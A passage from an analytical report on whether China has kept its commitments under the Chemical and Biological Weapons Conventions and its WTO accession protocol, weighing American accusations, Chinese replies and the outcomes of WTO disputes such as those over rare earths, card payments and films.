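China also stands to gain from the CWC, which obliges Japan to supply the money, equipment and experts to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons the Japanese army left in China in 1945. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says these weapons have been found at more than 120 locations. The Chinese government says they have poisoned over 2,000 people since the war.

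Japan missed four deadlines, starting with 2007, for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, which China blames on "insufficient attention and input" in Tokyo. The work has since sped up. Japan had destroyed 65,903 items by March 2023 and 118,620 by the end of 2024, out of about 153,700 declared. More may still be buried, since NTI cites an estimate of 700,000 abandoned munitions. The OPCW's director-general visited the sites in Jilin province from 31 August to 5 September 2026, and a Chinese spokesperson then pressed Japan to finish "without further delay" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026).

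The clean-up of Japanese chemical weapons gives China a reason to support the treaty other than fear of inspectors. It also inflates the inspection count, because 146 of the 621 inspections China had received by April 2023 concerned those weapons and tested Japan's performance more than China's.

China has accepted hundreds of OPCW visits to check its declarations, but it opposes giving the organisation a role in identifying who has used chemical weapons. In 2018 it voted against the decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to do this in Syria. It then voted against the OPCW's budget for five years running because the budget paid for that work. China argued that the team had no basis in the convention and that its findings would not "stand the test of facts and history".

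### American doubts about the chemical record

The United States has changed its assessment of China's record on chemical weapons several times. The entries up to 2012 come from NTI, which compared successive U.S. reports.

| Year of the report | The State Department's view |
|---|---|
| 2001 | China has an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile |
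| 2005 | China could mobilise production, but there is too little information to say whether it has an offensive research programme |
| 2010 | The United States cannot confirm that China has fully declared its past programme |
| 2011 | China's declaration of its past programme is accurate |
| 2012 | No compliance issue listed |
| 2021–2024 | The United States cannot certify China's compliance, because of research on drugs and toxins |

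In 2010 the department cited a spill of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory. China should have declared the chemical even if the factory made it only as a brief step in producing a medicine. In 2011 the department accepted China's account of its old weapons programme. This is strong evidence in China's favour because the same government had made the accusations. It is unclear what persuaded the department, although OPCW inspectors had by then been visiting China for more than a decade.

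The newer concern is pharmaceutical-based agents, medical drugs that can also knock people out or kill them. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, is the best-known example. Russian special forces used fentanyl derivatives to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, and more than a hundred hostages died. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) said that scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of such drugs and were making and testing them. It added that Chinese military medical institutions were studying "diverse families of potent toxins".

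The department certified that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria were breaking the CWC, but said only that it could not certify China's compliance. It did not name the institute or publish the research. An army doctor might also study fentanyl to treat soldiers exposed to it, and readers cannot rule that out from the public version of the report.

China also disputes how the CWC applies to drugs that act on the central nervous system. The treaty permits some toxic chemicals, typically tear gas, for law enforcement. In December 2021 the OPCW's members decided by 85 votes to 10 that spraying such drugs does not qualify. China objected in a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, arguing that each state may choose its own methods of law enforcement if the types and quantities of chemicals are suitable. According to the U.S. State Department, when American officials raised aerosolised fentanyl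 in November 2023, China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. The reply did not address whether Chinese laboratories have developed a fentanyl spray. If they have developed one for the police, China would be in breach under the majority's reading of the treaty but could claim to comply under its own reading.

China postponed a 2020 video meeting with the United States on Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) issues for unspecified "technical reasons" and cancelled the replacement planned for early 2022. The two governments did discuss the subject in Washington in November 2023.

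The United States sanctioned Chinese entities over chemical transfers, mostly to Iran, in 1997, 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2005. China has aligned its export controls with those of the Australia Group, an informal association of suppliers that it has not joined. It has also published a few cases in which its officials stopped shipments to Iran and North Korea, including sodium cyanide. Such public examples of Chinese enforcement are rare, and NTI found that officials were reluctant to discuss violations and that local authorities sometimes hesitated to act against powerful state-owned companies.

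### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the BWC forbids a state to develop, make, acquire or keep germs or toxins unless disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose justifies the type and amount. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. As in the CWC, legality depends on purpose, so a flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a vaccine laboratory but not in a weapons programme. But the BWC has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors to make compliance measurable.

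Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to destroy any biological weapons it has or divert them to peaceful purposes, but the treaty does not require anyone to verify this. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

In 1987 the parties began exchanging annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, biodefence research and vaccine factories. They also agreed to report past offensive programmes. The declarations are a political commitment, and nobody audits them. China has filed one every year since 1989, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That record is better than most, as only a little over 110 of the treaty's 186 parties filed in 2024.

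China has passed laws to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. It made the illegal production and release of pathogens a crime in 2001, and its 2021 biosecurity law bans developing or possessing biological weapons. Neither law would reveal secret work by the army, because the army would not apply for a licence to do it.

### The alleged Chinese programme

The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. Its 2025 Compliance Report lists ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularaemia as agents that China "reportedly" made into weapons. It places production at two facilities, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, in central China. China has never mentioned these facilities in its annual declarations or acknowledged any offensive programme.

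China acceded to the BWC in November 1984, so if the programme lasted until the late 1980s, China ran it for several years in breach of Article I. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the 2022 edition gave 1987 as the end date. But the department places production at the two sites "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972", a year in which Beijing did not sign. (The government in Taiwan did, which may explain the error.) The unclassified report therefore does not make clear what China was doing between 1984 and the programme's end, the only period in which the work would have been illegal under this treaty.

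On Article II, the department says it lacks "sufficient information" to determine whether China eliminated the old programme, but does not call this a violation. The Washington Times (2025) misstated the dispute in a report on the assessment by describing the programme as "declared", when the American complaint is that China never declared it.

The State Department is also concerned about current research. It writes that Chinese military medical institutions worked on toxins and biotechnology "with potential BW applications" in 2024, and that China's annual declarations leave out research on marine toxins. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to obtain biological agents for use as weapons. It says that Russia and North Korea have such programmes today and are violating the treaty, but it reports only "concerns" about China.

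Small changes in this wording can attract too much attention. When the 2021 edition dropped the word "potential" from a description of China's activities, The Washington Times (2021) took the omission as a sign of new intelligence. By 2025 the word had returned, in a slightly different phrase.

Some of the research behind these concerns is public. The Washington Times (2024) cites a 2014 article in the *Journal of Applied Biomedicine*, funded by China's main state science foundation, that identified three types of marine toxin as potential biological weapons. An openly published article is weak evidence of a secret programme, since scientists working on defence also need to know which toxins an enemy might use. One of the three, saxitoxin, is also on the CWC's Schedule 1, so China must declare any laboratory that makes more than 100 grams of it in a year. Inspectors could still miss a dangerous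 amount, because 100 grams is enough to kill a great many people.

In the 2025 Compliance Report, the department writes that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, and that it "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. The department does not say that China has used AI in this way, and any country with competent biologists could use the same tools.

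China rejects the accusations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the 2024 findings false and said the United States was inventing threats as a pretext for containing other countries. China has sometimes avoided discussing details, as it did in the chemical dispute. It did not join a video meeting on its BWC compliance in 2020, again citing technical problems, and refused another meeting in 2021.

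### The protocol that the United States rejected

China can point out that it has asked for inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 the parties to the BWC negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. The talks collapsed, and China's foreign ministry says it "regretted" the failure.

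The American objection had some merit, because weapons-grade germs can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. But the United States cannot fairly treat the lack of verified information about China as suspicious without acknowledging that it rejected a system meant to provide such information.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, possibly with binding measures. China argued in a paper to the group that a verification mechanism is "the most effective way to ensure compliance". Its record under the CWC makes its support for verification more credible, since it has accepted more industry inspections than any other country. But calling for verification commits China to little until there is a text to accept or refuse, and its opposition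 to the OPCW's Syria investigators suggests that it might resist an inspectorate with strong powers. China could also act without a new treaty, for instance by inviting foreign scientists to the alleged sites in Beijing and Lingbao.

### What the evidence shows

China has kept the chemical weapons commitments that outsiders can check. It filed its declarations, destroyed its former production facilities and admitted inspectors. By 2011 its account of its old programme had been accepted by both the OPCW, which had access, and the United States, which had a motive to find fault. The allegation about drugs and toxins remains disputed.

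China's compliance with the BWC is disputed on both main articles. It has filed annual declarations as promised, but judging whether they are complete depends on American claims that nobody outside the US government can test. The allegation about the 1980s would be serious if true, but the published evidence for it is a few sentences long.

This dispute has no obvious way to end without inspections. To prove a breach of Article I, an accuser has to show the purpose of a laboratory's work. Satellite images and journal articles rarely reveal that, and the best evidence is in military orders, weapons tests and conversations with staff. If China is innocent, it would also struggle to prove it, because no international body has the authority to examine its laboratories and report that they are clean. The old programme is even harder to investigate. Freeze-dried bacteria destroyed in 1988 would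 probably have left little to find today, so even a new inspectorate might never settle whether China complied with Article II.

It can be reasonable to suspect a party that no one inspects. The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 and ran an offensive programme anyway, as President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992. But inspections can also miss a great deal. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in September 2017. In March 2018, according to the U.S. State Department, it tried to kill two people in Britain with Novichok, a nerve agent from a programme it had never declared. Routine inspectors had checked what Russia showed them. China's 710 inspections have the same limitation, since no one has used a challenge inspection to look anywhere else.

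The comparison also cannot prove that inspectors made China comply better with the CWC than with the BWC. China had other reasons to comply with the CWC, including the Japanese weapons and its huge chemical industry, which would have lost trade in some listed chemicals if China had stayed outside the treaty. Chemical weapons are also easier to monitor, because an army needs tons of them, whereas a small stock of bacteria can be regrown. And the CWC legally required China to declare its past programme, while the BWC's parties only made a political promise to declare theirs. This duty may have done as much as the inspections to settle the American doubts about China's chemical past.

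China may have behaved equally well, or equally badly, under both treaties. It would still look more compliant on chemical weapons, because inspections produce a public record of cooperation and the BWC has no inspections.

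## The promises made on joining the WTO

China's trade commitments are far more numerous than its promises on biological weapons, and they are easier to check because an exporter knows what tariff it paid and whether it got a licence. China asked in July 1986 to resume its place in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, and applied to join the WTO in December 1995, according to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party*. It became a member on 11 December 2001. GAO's *World Trade Organization*, a study by the audit office of the US Congress, counted nearly 700 separate commitments to reform Chinese trade rules. China also promised to open its market in more than 7,000 kinds of goods and nine broad service sectors.

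### What the accession protocol added

All WTO members must treat one another's goods equally, keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and avoid discriminating against imports inside their borders. China accepted much more than that in its accession protocol, the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), and in promises attached to it. Few earlier entrants had taken on extra duties of this kind. The main ones were:

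- China may enforce only those trade laws that it has published. It must normally allow time for comment before they take effect, and it promised to translate them into an official WTO language within 90 days.
- China must let market forces set prices in every sector, apart from a short list of goods and services. It also promised that state-owned firms would buy and sell on commercial grounds, without government influence.
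- China must report every subsidy to the WTO, product by product, and had to end at once any subsidy that depended on exporting or on using Chinese goods.
- Chinese authorities may not make permission to import or invest conditional on the transfer of technology.

The protocol expressly covers provincial and city governments too.

China also agreed to temporary terms worse than other members'. For 12 years, other countries could restrict a surge of Chinese imports more easily than a surge from elsewhere. For 15 years, they could disregard Chinese prices when deciding whether a Chinese firm was dumping (selling abroad for less than at home), unless the firm showed that its industry operated under market conditions. Investigators who use another country's costs instead usually find more dumping and set higher duties. The 15-year provision expired in December 2016, but the United States and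 the European Union still found ways to disregard Chinese prices, which China considers a broken promise.

### Tariffs, laws and services

China's record is best on tariffs. It agreed to a ceiling, or bound rate, for every product, as USTR noted at the time. The average tariff on industrial goods was to fall to 9.4%, and the tariff on cars from 80% or 100% to 25% by 2006, according to a summary by JMCTI, a Japanese machinery trade association. The average for all goods fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% in 2010, according to a 2018 Chinese government white paper. China has since cut its applied rates, the ones it actually charges, to an average of about 7.5%, well below the ceilings.

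*China's Compliance with World Trade Organization Obligations* (2004), a review for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body that is usually critical of Beijing, found that China had generally cut tariffs on time. China has kept its tariff commitments, with one large exception. Since 2018 it has charged extra duties on American goods in retaliation for American tariffs.

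China also rewrote many of its trade laws. According to the 2018 white paper, officials reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and rules and more than 190,000 local ones. Before accession, most companies needed government approval to import or export. China had promised to end that restriction within three years of joining, and a new foreign trade law did so for most goods in July 2004, about five months early.

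China did less well at publishing its rules. The 2004 review found that transparency had improved, but unevenly and by less than China had promised. USTR still called the record "poor" in its report on 2021, according to GHY's *USTR Criticizes China's WTO Compliance in Annual Report*. Outsiders can easily test this complaint by checking whether a translation exists after 90 days. Unpublished rules also affect the other promises, because a foreign company cannot show that an official broke a rule it has never seen.

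China formally opened many service sectors but then made some of them hard to enter. Most of the remaining deadlines fell on 11 December 2006, according to USTR's *2011 Report To Congress On China's WTO Compliance*. Electronic payments are the clearest failure. China had promised to let foreign companies process card payments in its own currency, but it kept rules that favoured China UnionPay, a state-backed network. The United States won a WTO case over this in 2012. American Express received a licence only in 2020, through a joint venture, and Mastercard's joint venture got one in 2023. China broke this commitment for more than a decade and has since partly met it.

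Other service companies report obstacles that are harder to document. In the passage that GHY quotes, USTR complained of "informal bans on entry and expansion" and of regulators who decide case by case. A foreign insurer may have a legal right to open branches and still wait years for each permit. Delaying only foreign applicants would be paper compliance, because the law would have changed without opening the market. But an outsider has to compare many applications to tell discrimination from slow bureaucracy.

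### Subsidies and government purchasing

For years after joining the WTO, China broke its duty to report every subsidy. It did not file its first notification until 2006, more than four years after joining, and it left out subsidies from provincial and local governments until 2016. This omission was serious because local governments provide much of China's industrial support.

China's recent record on subsidy notifications looks better when compared with other members'. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) reports that only 73 members had filed their 2025 notifications by 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, and 93 had not. China had filed, since the committee was already reviewing its notification. Filing does not on its own show that China's list of subsidies is complete, but because most members neglect this duty, China's failures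 to meet it are weak evidence of unusual bad faith.

The argument over completeness depends partly on what counts as a subsidy. On 1 June 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a report claiming that Chinese companies received the most industrial subsidies, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM urges OECD to avoid politicizing research reports* (2026). Xinhua's *China says OECD report findings on industrial subsidies one-sided, arbitrary* (2026) reported the reply from China's commerce ministry, which said that its policies "strictly comply" with WTO rules and that the OECD had departed from the WTO's understanding of a subsidy.

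The ministry's legal argument has some merit. WTO rules ban outright only subsidies tied to exports or to the use of domestic goods. A member may grant most others, although its trading partners can retaliate if they prove harm. Cheap supplies count as a subsidy only if a government or a "public body" provides them. In 2011 WTO judges held that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. A state-owned steelmaker that sells cheap steel to carmakers may therefore give them a large advantage without granting a subsidy in the WTO's sense. China could leave that advantage out of its notification and still comply.

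The WTO has a separate agreement on government purchasing that opens public contracts to foreign bidders, and members may choose whether to join. In 2001 China said that it intended to join and would begin negotiations as soon as possible. It applied in December 2007 and has improved its offer several times, but the existing parties have wanted more, especially on purchases by state-owned firms. China has not broken its promise, which was to negotiate, but companies that expected a share of Chinese public contracts within a few years have waited a quarter of a century.

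### Technology transfer

The most politically damaging charge against China is that it makes foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market. Article 7.3 of the protocol obliges China to ensure that no national or local authority makes the right to invest conditional on "performance requirements of any kind", and lists technology transfer as an example. It also bars China from enforcing contract terms that impose such requirements. A Chinese law that required foreign investors to share their designs would clearly breach this article.

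The alleged pressure is usually less direct. Until 2018 a foreign carmaker could own no more than half of a car plant in China, so it needed a Chinese partner, which was often state-owned. The partner could ask for technology as a condition of the deal. The ownership cap itself was legal, because WTO rules give foreigners no general right to invest in manufacturing. The foreign company also needed permits from several agencies. An official could ask for more technical detail than a safety review required, or mention in a meeting that approval would come faster if the company shared more with its partner.

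Article 7.3 restricts authorities, so a request from a partner acting on its own account would not breach it. A hint from an official would breach it if approval depended on the answer. The two are hard to tell apart when the partner belongs to the same city government that issues the permits.

In March 2018 USTR found that China used ownership limits and administrative approvals to pressure American companies into transferring technology. USTR made the finding under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to act against foreign practices it considers unreasonable, even if they violate no international agreement. The finding therefore did not establish that China had broken the protocol. USTR did take one part of its complaint to the WTO, about written rules that gave foreign owners of technology worse licensing terms than Chinese owners. China amended those rules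 in March 2019.

USTR relied heavily on company testimony and business surveys because Chinese officials had rarely put their demands in writing. Many companies would speak only anonymously because they feared losing business in China. That fear is believable, but the anonymity prevents outsiders from checking individual accounts. European companies, which had no part in the American case, described similar treatment. In a 2019 survey by the European Union's chamber of commerce in China, 20% of members said they had felt compelled to transfer technology. Pressure was probably common, but it is less certain how much of it came from officials.

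China answers that no Chinese law requires such transfers and that foreign companies signed the contracts voluntarily because they expected to profit. This is partly persuasive, since many companies made a great deal of money in China and could have stayed away. But the lack of a written law does not settle the matter, because Article 7.3 covers "any other means of approval". A company can also sign a contract willingly after an official has made clear that it will get no permit otherwise.

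In March 2019, during trade talks with the United States, China passed a Foreign Investment Law that forbids officials to force technology transfers by administrative means. It took effect in January 2020. China has also removed many ownership caps, including the last one on passenger cars in 2022. The ban depends on foreign companies being willing to accuse the officials who license them. Removing the caps probably did more, because a company that needs no local partner cannot be pressed by one to hand over technology.

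USTR's April 2026 intellectual property review still lists technology transfer as a concern, National Law Review reports, and the office is checking whether China kept its related promises in the Phase One agreement. In 2026 it was also due to begin a four-year review of its 2018 action, according to Mondaq's *USTR Releases The President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026). China's compliance with Article 7.3 is disputed. The public evidence makes some breaches before 2020 likely, but no WTO panel has ruled on the informal pressure to transfer technology.

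### Broken rules and disappointed expectations

American officials judge China's overall record much more harshly than its parts suggest. In a recent annual report, USTR called China's compliance "poor" and accused it of "violating, disregarding and evading" WTO rules (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Predatory Chinese trade practices may require extra WTO responses USTR says*). When presenting the report on 2024, Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, said that China's state-directed approach runs counter to the WTO's "norms and principles" (USTR, 2025). In October 2026, a senior American trade official accused Beijing of targeting entire industries for global dominance while keeping a non-market system (The Star, *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints*, 2026).

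China rejects these verdicts just as broadly. In 2024 its commerce ministry called USTR's accusations false and said they distorted what China had achieved in building a "socialist market economy", according to Prensa Latina's *China rejects US report and reiterates commitment to WTO* (2024). China claimed in its 2018 white paper that it had fulfilled its accession commitments, but the late subsidy reports and the card payment rules show that this claim is overstated.

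More neutral judges have tended to take positions between those of the two governments. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, said on the tenth anniversary of China's entry that it had "done really well" in carrying out its long list of commitments, though he added that no country was above criticism. Caixin Global's *Why China Hasn’t Broken WTO Rules* (2018) quotes him in China's defence, but as head of the WTO he had reason to be polite about a large member. Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018), writing for the free-market Cato Institute, found "great strides" toward full compliance and said that even greater ones remained. They wanted the United States to bring more WTO complaints, which makes sense only if the existing rules cover much of what China does.

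In *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance*, Harvard law professor Mark Wu (2016) doubts that WTO rules can fully address China's economy, because it has a structure that the WTO's negotiators did not foresee. Ownership, appointments and informal relationships tie together the state, the Communist Party and nominally private firms. Important parts of this system took shape after China joined in 2001, including the commission that holds the central government's shares in the largest state firms, which dates from 2003.

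Wu's point applies, for example, to a company that has no state shareholder but whose managers answer to a Party committee. WTO law has to treat such a company as either part of the government or a private business, and neither description fits well. Wu finds that the WTO handles disputes effectively when a Chinese policy, such as an export quota, resembles those of other countries. It struggles when the relevant rule is vague or when rich countries deliberately kept the subject out of the WTO. He also credits China with complying willingly when it lost cases. On his account, members could keep winning cases against China and still grow more dissatisfied.

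Gao (2021), in *WTO Reform and China*, argues that most of the problems concerning China predate the current alarm. China's accession protocol partly supports this view. Its negotiators knew they were admitting an economy full of state firms, so they wrote clauses about prices, subsidies and state trading. They may not have foreseen that the Party's role in business would grow again.

USTR itself has come close to Wu's position. In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled for China in a dispute over American energy tax credits, and USTR (2026) responded that existing WTO rules are "inadequate" to deal with excess capacity (factories that can produce far more than the market needs). If the rules do not cover excess capacity, China does not break them by building too many factories. The United States can still have a serious grievance, but it is about the terms the country agreed to in 2001.

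USTR's latest annual report, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), published in March, has separate sections on China's adoption of market-oriented principles and its compliance with WTO rules. The table applies this sensible division to the main American complaints.

| Complaint | What China promised | Broken rule or disappointed expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Late and partial subsidy reports | To report every subsidy | Broken rule, though most members are now late |
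| Unpublished or untranslated trade laws | To publish before enforcing, and to translate within 90 days | Broken rule in each case that someone documents |
| Card payments closed to foreign firms | To open the market by December 2006 | Broken rule, partly repaired since 2020 |
| Pressure to transfer technology | Not to make approvals depend on it | Broken rule if officials applied the pressure |
| Government direction of state firms | To leave their buying and selling to commercial judgement | Broken rule if someone can show it for particular deals |
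| Staying outside the procurement agreement | To negotiate | Disappointed expectation |
| Industrial plans and excess capacity | Nothing specific | Mostly disappointed expectation |

China's compliance is hardest to judge on state firms. China did not promise to sell them, to remove Party committees from companies or to stop writing industrial plans. Nor did it explicitly promise to become a market economy, and the anti-dumping clause even set out what other members could do while it was not one. But China did promise that market forces would set prices and that state firms would trade on commercial grounds. USTR is right that officials breach these commitments when they tell a state firm whom to buy from. Other governments have rarely tested the promises before a WTO panel, partly because such instructions, like the hints about technology, are seldom written down.

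USTR's description of China's record as "poor" is therefore fair for transparency, subsidy reporting before 2016 and parts of the services market, but wrong for tariffs and the right to import and export. As a judgement of China's whole membership, it relies heavily on the view that China should have become a more open market economy. Williams (2019), summarising an earlier USTR report for the steel trade press, noted the complaint that China was moving further from an open market. That was probably true, but China could do so without changing its tariffs or most of its revised trade laws.

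## Lost WTO cases and what China did next

When another WTO member wins a case accusing China of breaking a trade commitment, China has to respond in public, and the winner can say whether the response is good enough.

### From complaint to retaliation

A complaint begins with talks between the two governments. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally three trade experts, to rule on the case. Until 2019 either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. The loser gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its measure, usually no more than 15 months. If the two sides disagree about whether the change is enough, a compliance panel decides. If the winner is still unsatisfied, it can ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods up to an amount that arbitrators set.

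The WTO does not award compensation for harm already done, so a government can break a rule for as long as a case lasts, then stop and pay nothing. An early case against China shows this advantage. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) reports that China charged 25% on car parts imported as kits, compared with a normal tariff of 10%, and repealed the charge by 31 August 2009 after losing the case. The dispute had taken about three and a half years. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, by the law professor Weihuan Zhou, notes that China's car industry was the second largest in the world by the time the dispute ended.

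The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Third World Network reports that 130 countries back a proposal to start filling the seats, but in 2026 the United States blocked it for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A member that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no judges. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing to China over energy tax credits. China did the same in 2023, when a panel ruled against some of its retaliatory duties on American goods.

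China has given up this escape route in disputes with some WTO members. In 2020 it joined the EU and others in an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals. World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China* (2025) lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom among the arrangement's current members. The United States is not a member.

### How China's record compares

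By October 2021 other WTO members had filed 47 complaints against China about 34 separate matters, 27 of which were finished. The parties had settled 15, and the other 12 went to a ruling. China lost all 12 at least in part and took formal steps to comply in each, though in one it left its restrictions on film imports in place. The settlements are harder to judge because in two of them, with Mexico over textile subsidies and with Brazil over sugar, the governments gave no detailed account of what China had changed.

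Compliance panels have ruled against China twice, over duties on American steel and on American chicken. No member has received permission to retaliate against China, although the United States has asked for it in two disputes over grain.

The United States and the European Union have faced many more complaints than China, partly because they trade more and have belonged to the WTO for longer. CSIS's *The WTO in Wonderland* compared the number of cases each member had faced by 2016 with its share of world trade, and found China's record "average". The table's figure for complaints against China is calculated from its 7.2% share of the total.

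| Count | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints faced by 2016 | About 37 | 128 | 82 |
| Compliance reviews | Two, both lost | Among the most of any member | Among the most of any member |
| Retaliation allowed against it | None | Several times | In disputes over bananas, hormone-treated beef and Airbus |
| Lost cases on which it was still reporting in May 2026 | None listed | Four | Two |

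The last row comes from World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026). One of the four American cases dates from 2000 and concerns copyright, and another concerns how the United States calculates anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. Arbitrators ruled in 2019 that China could retaliate in the anti-dumping case by up to $3.6 billion a year. The row makes China's record look somewhat better than it is, because a member can stop reporting once it declares that it has complied, even if the complainant disagrees.

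In the Cato Institute's *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations*, Simon Lester separates China's response to rulings from its wider compliance with WTO rules. He thinks China does a reasonably good job of responding to rulings, and that its record looks even better when compared with those of other members. The table supports his view of China's response to rulings but does not cover its wider compliance.

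### Webster and Zhou

Scholars disagree about how much China's formal changes matter. In *Paper Compliance*, Webster (2013) accepts that China has a strong record of carrying out rulings and has reformed its legal system to suit the WTO. But he concludes that these efforts amount to paper compliance, because changing a law does not guarantee a change in practice.

Zhou calls the record "impressive" but finds that China does the minimum. China corrects what the judges condemned but keeps the underlying policy goal, and sometimes pursues it another way. He thinks China complied partly because many of the rulings suited its own plans for reform. In his view, the United States and the EU exploit the same loopholes, and China "has merely become a similarly sophisticated player".

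The two agree on much of what happened but differ over how much the changes achieved and whether doing the minimum is a fault particular to China. Four cases show where each is more convincing.

### Raw materials and rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and in 2012 China produced more than 90% of the world's supply. It limited and taxed exports, which made the metals more expensive for foreign manufacturers than for Chinese ones. China had promised in its WTO accession protocol to abolish export taxes on all but a short list of products, and WTO rules generally forbid export quotas.

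China lost two WTO cases over its limits on raw material exports. The United States, the EU and Mexico brought the first in 2009, over materials such as bauxite, coke and zinc. The United States, the EU and Japan brought the second in 2012, over rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China argued that it was conserving scarce resources and reducing pollution from mining. The judges held that China's terms of accession left it no environmental defence for export taxes, although most other members may tax exports as they like. They rejected the conservation argument for quotas because China had not placed similar limits on its own users.

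China ended its rare-earth export quotas in January 2015 and its export taxes that May. It kept export licences and annual limits on mining and processing. The WTO ruling did not forbid limits on total output, because they affect Chinese buyers as well as foreign ones.

In 2016 the United States and the EU complained again, this time about similar restrictions on raw materials that the earlier cases had not covered. China quickly removed these too. Zhou treats this as a repeated breach, which was possible because a WTO ruling binds a member only on the measures in that case. A government acting in good faith would have checked its other export taxes after losing twice. Still, the case supports Zhou better than Webster, since foreign buyers were freed from quotas and taxes that Chinese buyers had never faced. (China's rare-earth controls of 2025 and 2026 rest on a different argument, national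 security.)

### Card payments

The card payments case began in 2010 with an American complaint about Chinese rules that favoured UnionPay. According to USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Electronic Payment Services*, banks had to put UnionPay's logo on cards they issued in China for payments in the local currency, and every cash machine and shop terminal had to accept UnionPay cards. A foreign network would have had to build its own system alongside one that every bank already had to use.

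On 16 July 2012, a WTO panel found that several of China's rules on electronic payments treated foreign networks less favourably than UnionPay (Mayer Brown, *WTO Panel Rules Against China In Dispute Over Electronic Payment Services*, 2012). The panel rejected the broader American claim that China had given UnionPay a monopoly over the whole market. Neither side appealed.

China repealed the rules and declared in 2013 that it had complied. The United States disagreed, according to Global Trade Relations (2022), but did not ask for a compliance panel. Foreign card networks still could not enter the market, because they needed a licence and China had no procedure for granting one. The government announced in 2015 that it would accept applications and published detailed rules over the next two years. By the time American Express got its licence, eight years after the ruling, Chinese shoppers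 mostly paid by phone through Alipay and WeChat Pay.

This case best supports Webster's argument. China removed the rules that the panel had condemned, but foreign companies remained shut out because no office would take their applications, so their right to enter the market was worth little in practice. There is some doubt about whether the delay itself broke the ruling, because the panel had not ordered China to issue licences by a certain date and the United States did not seek a compliance review.

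### Films and publications

China allowed only approved state companies to import films, books, recordings and videos, although it had promised in 2001 to let all companies import nearly all goods. The United States challenged this at the WTO in 2007 and won. China lost its appeal in December 2009.

Reserving imports for state firms helps China's censors, who can more easily watch a few state importers than many private ones. The WTO judges held that China could keep censoring content without this restriction. China then rewrote its rules on books, recordings and videos, but left two measures on films unchanged.

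In February 2012 the two governments settled the film dispute with a memorandum. China agreed to admit 14 more foreign films a year in formats such as 3D, on top of the existing 20, under contracts that give the studio a share of ticket sales, and to raise that share to 25%. Hollywood earned more money, but China did not open film importing to other companies, although the ruling required it to.

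Zhou regards films as the only major failure of compliance in the finished cases. He also admits that outsiders cannot easily tell how officials decide who may import books and recordings under the new rules, so Webster's doubts about legal change are reasonable for books, though unproven. His label does not fit films, because China openly kept its rules rather than pretending to change them. It offered the United States something else in exchange, and the United States accepted.

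### Electrical steel

In April 2010 China put duties on American grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in transformer cores. It claimed that American producers were dumping the steel and receiving subsidies. The alleged subsidies included "Buy America" rules in the 2009 economic stimulus law, according to USTR's *Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Grain Oriented Flat-Rolled Electrical Steel*. The United States challenged the duties that September and won in 2012, both before the panel and on appeal.

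China's commerce ministry responded by reopening its investigation. In 2013 it issued a new decision that kept duties in place (Carlson 2016), and the United States asked for a compliance panel. China let the duties end in April 2015. On 31 July the panel largely upheld the American complaint, finding that China had not given enough evidence that American steel had pushed down prices or harmed Chinese producers, according to Inside Trade's *WTO Panel Faults China Over GOES Implementation After China Lifts Duties*. The duties had already ended after five years in force, and American exporters had no claim to recover their losses.

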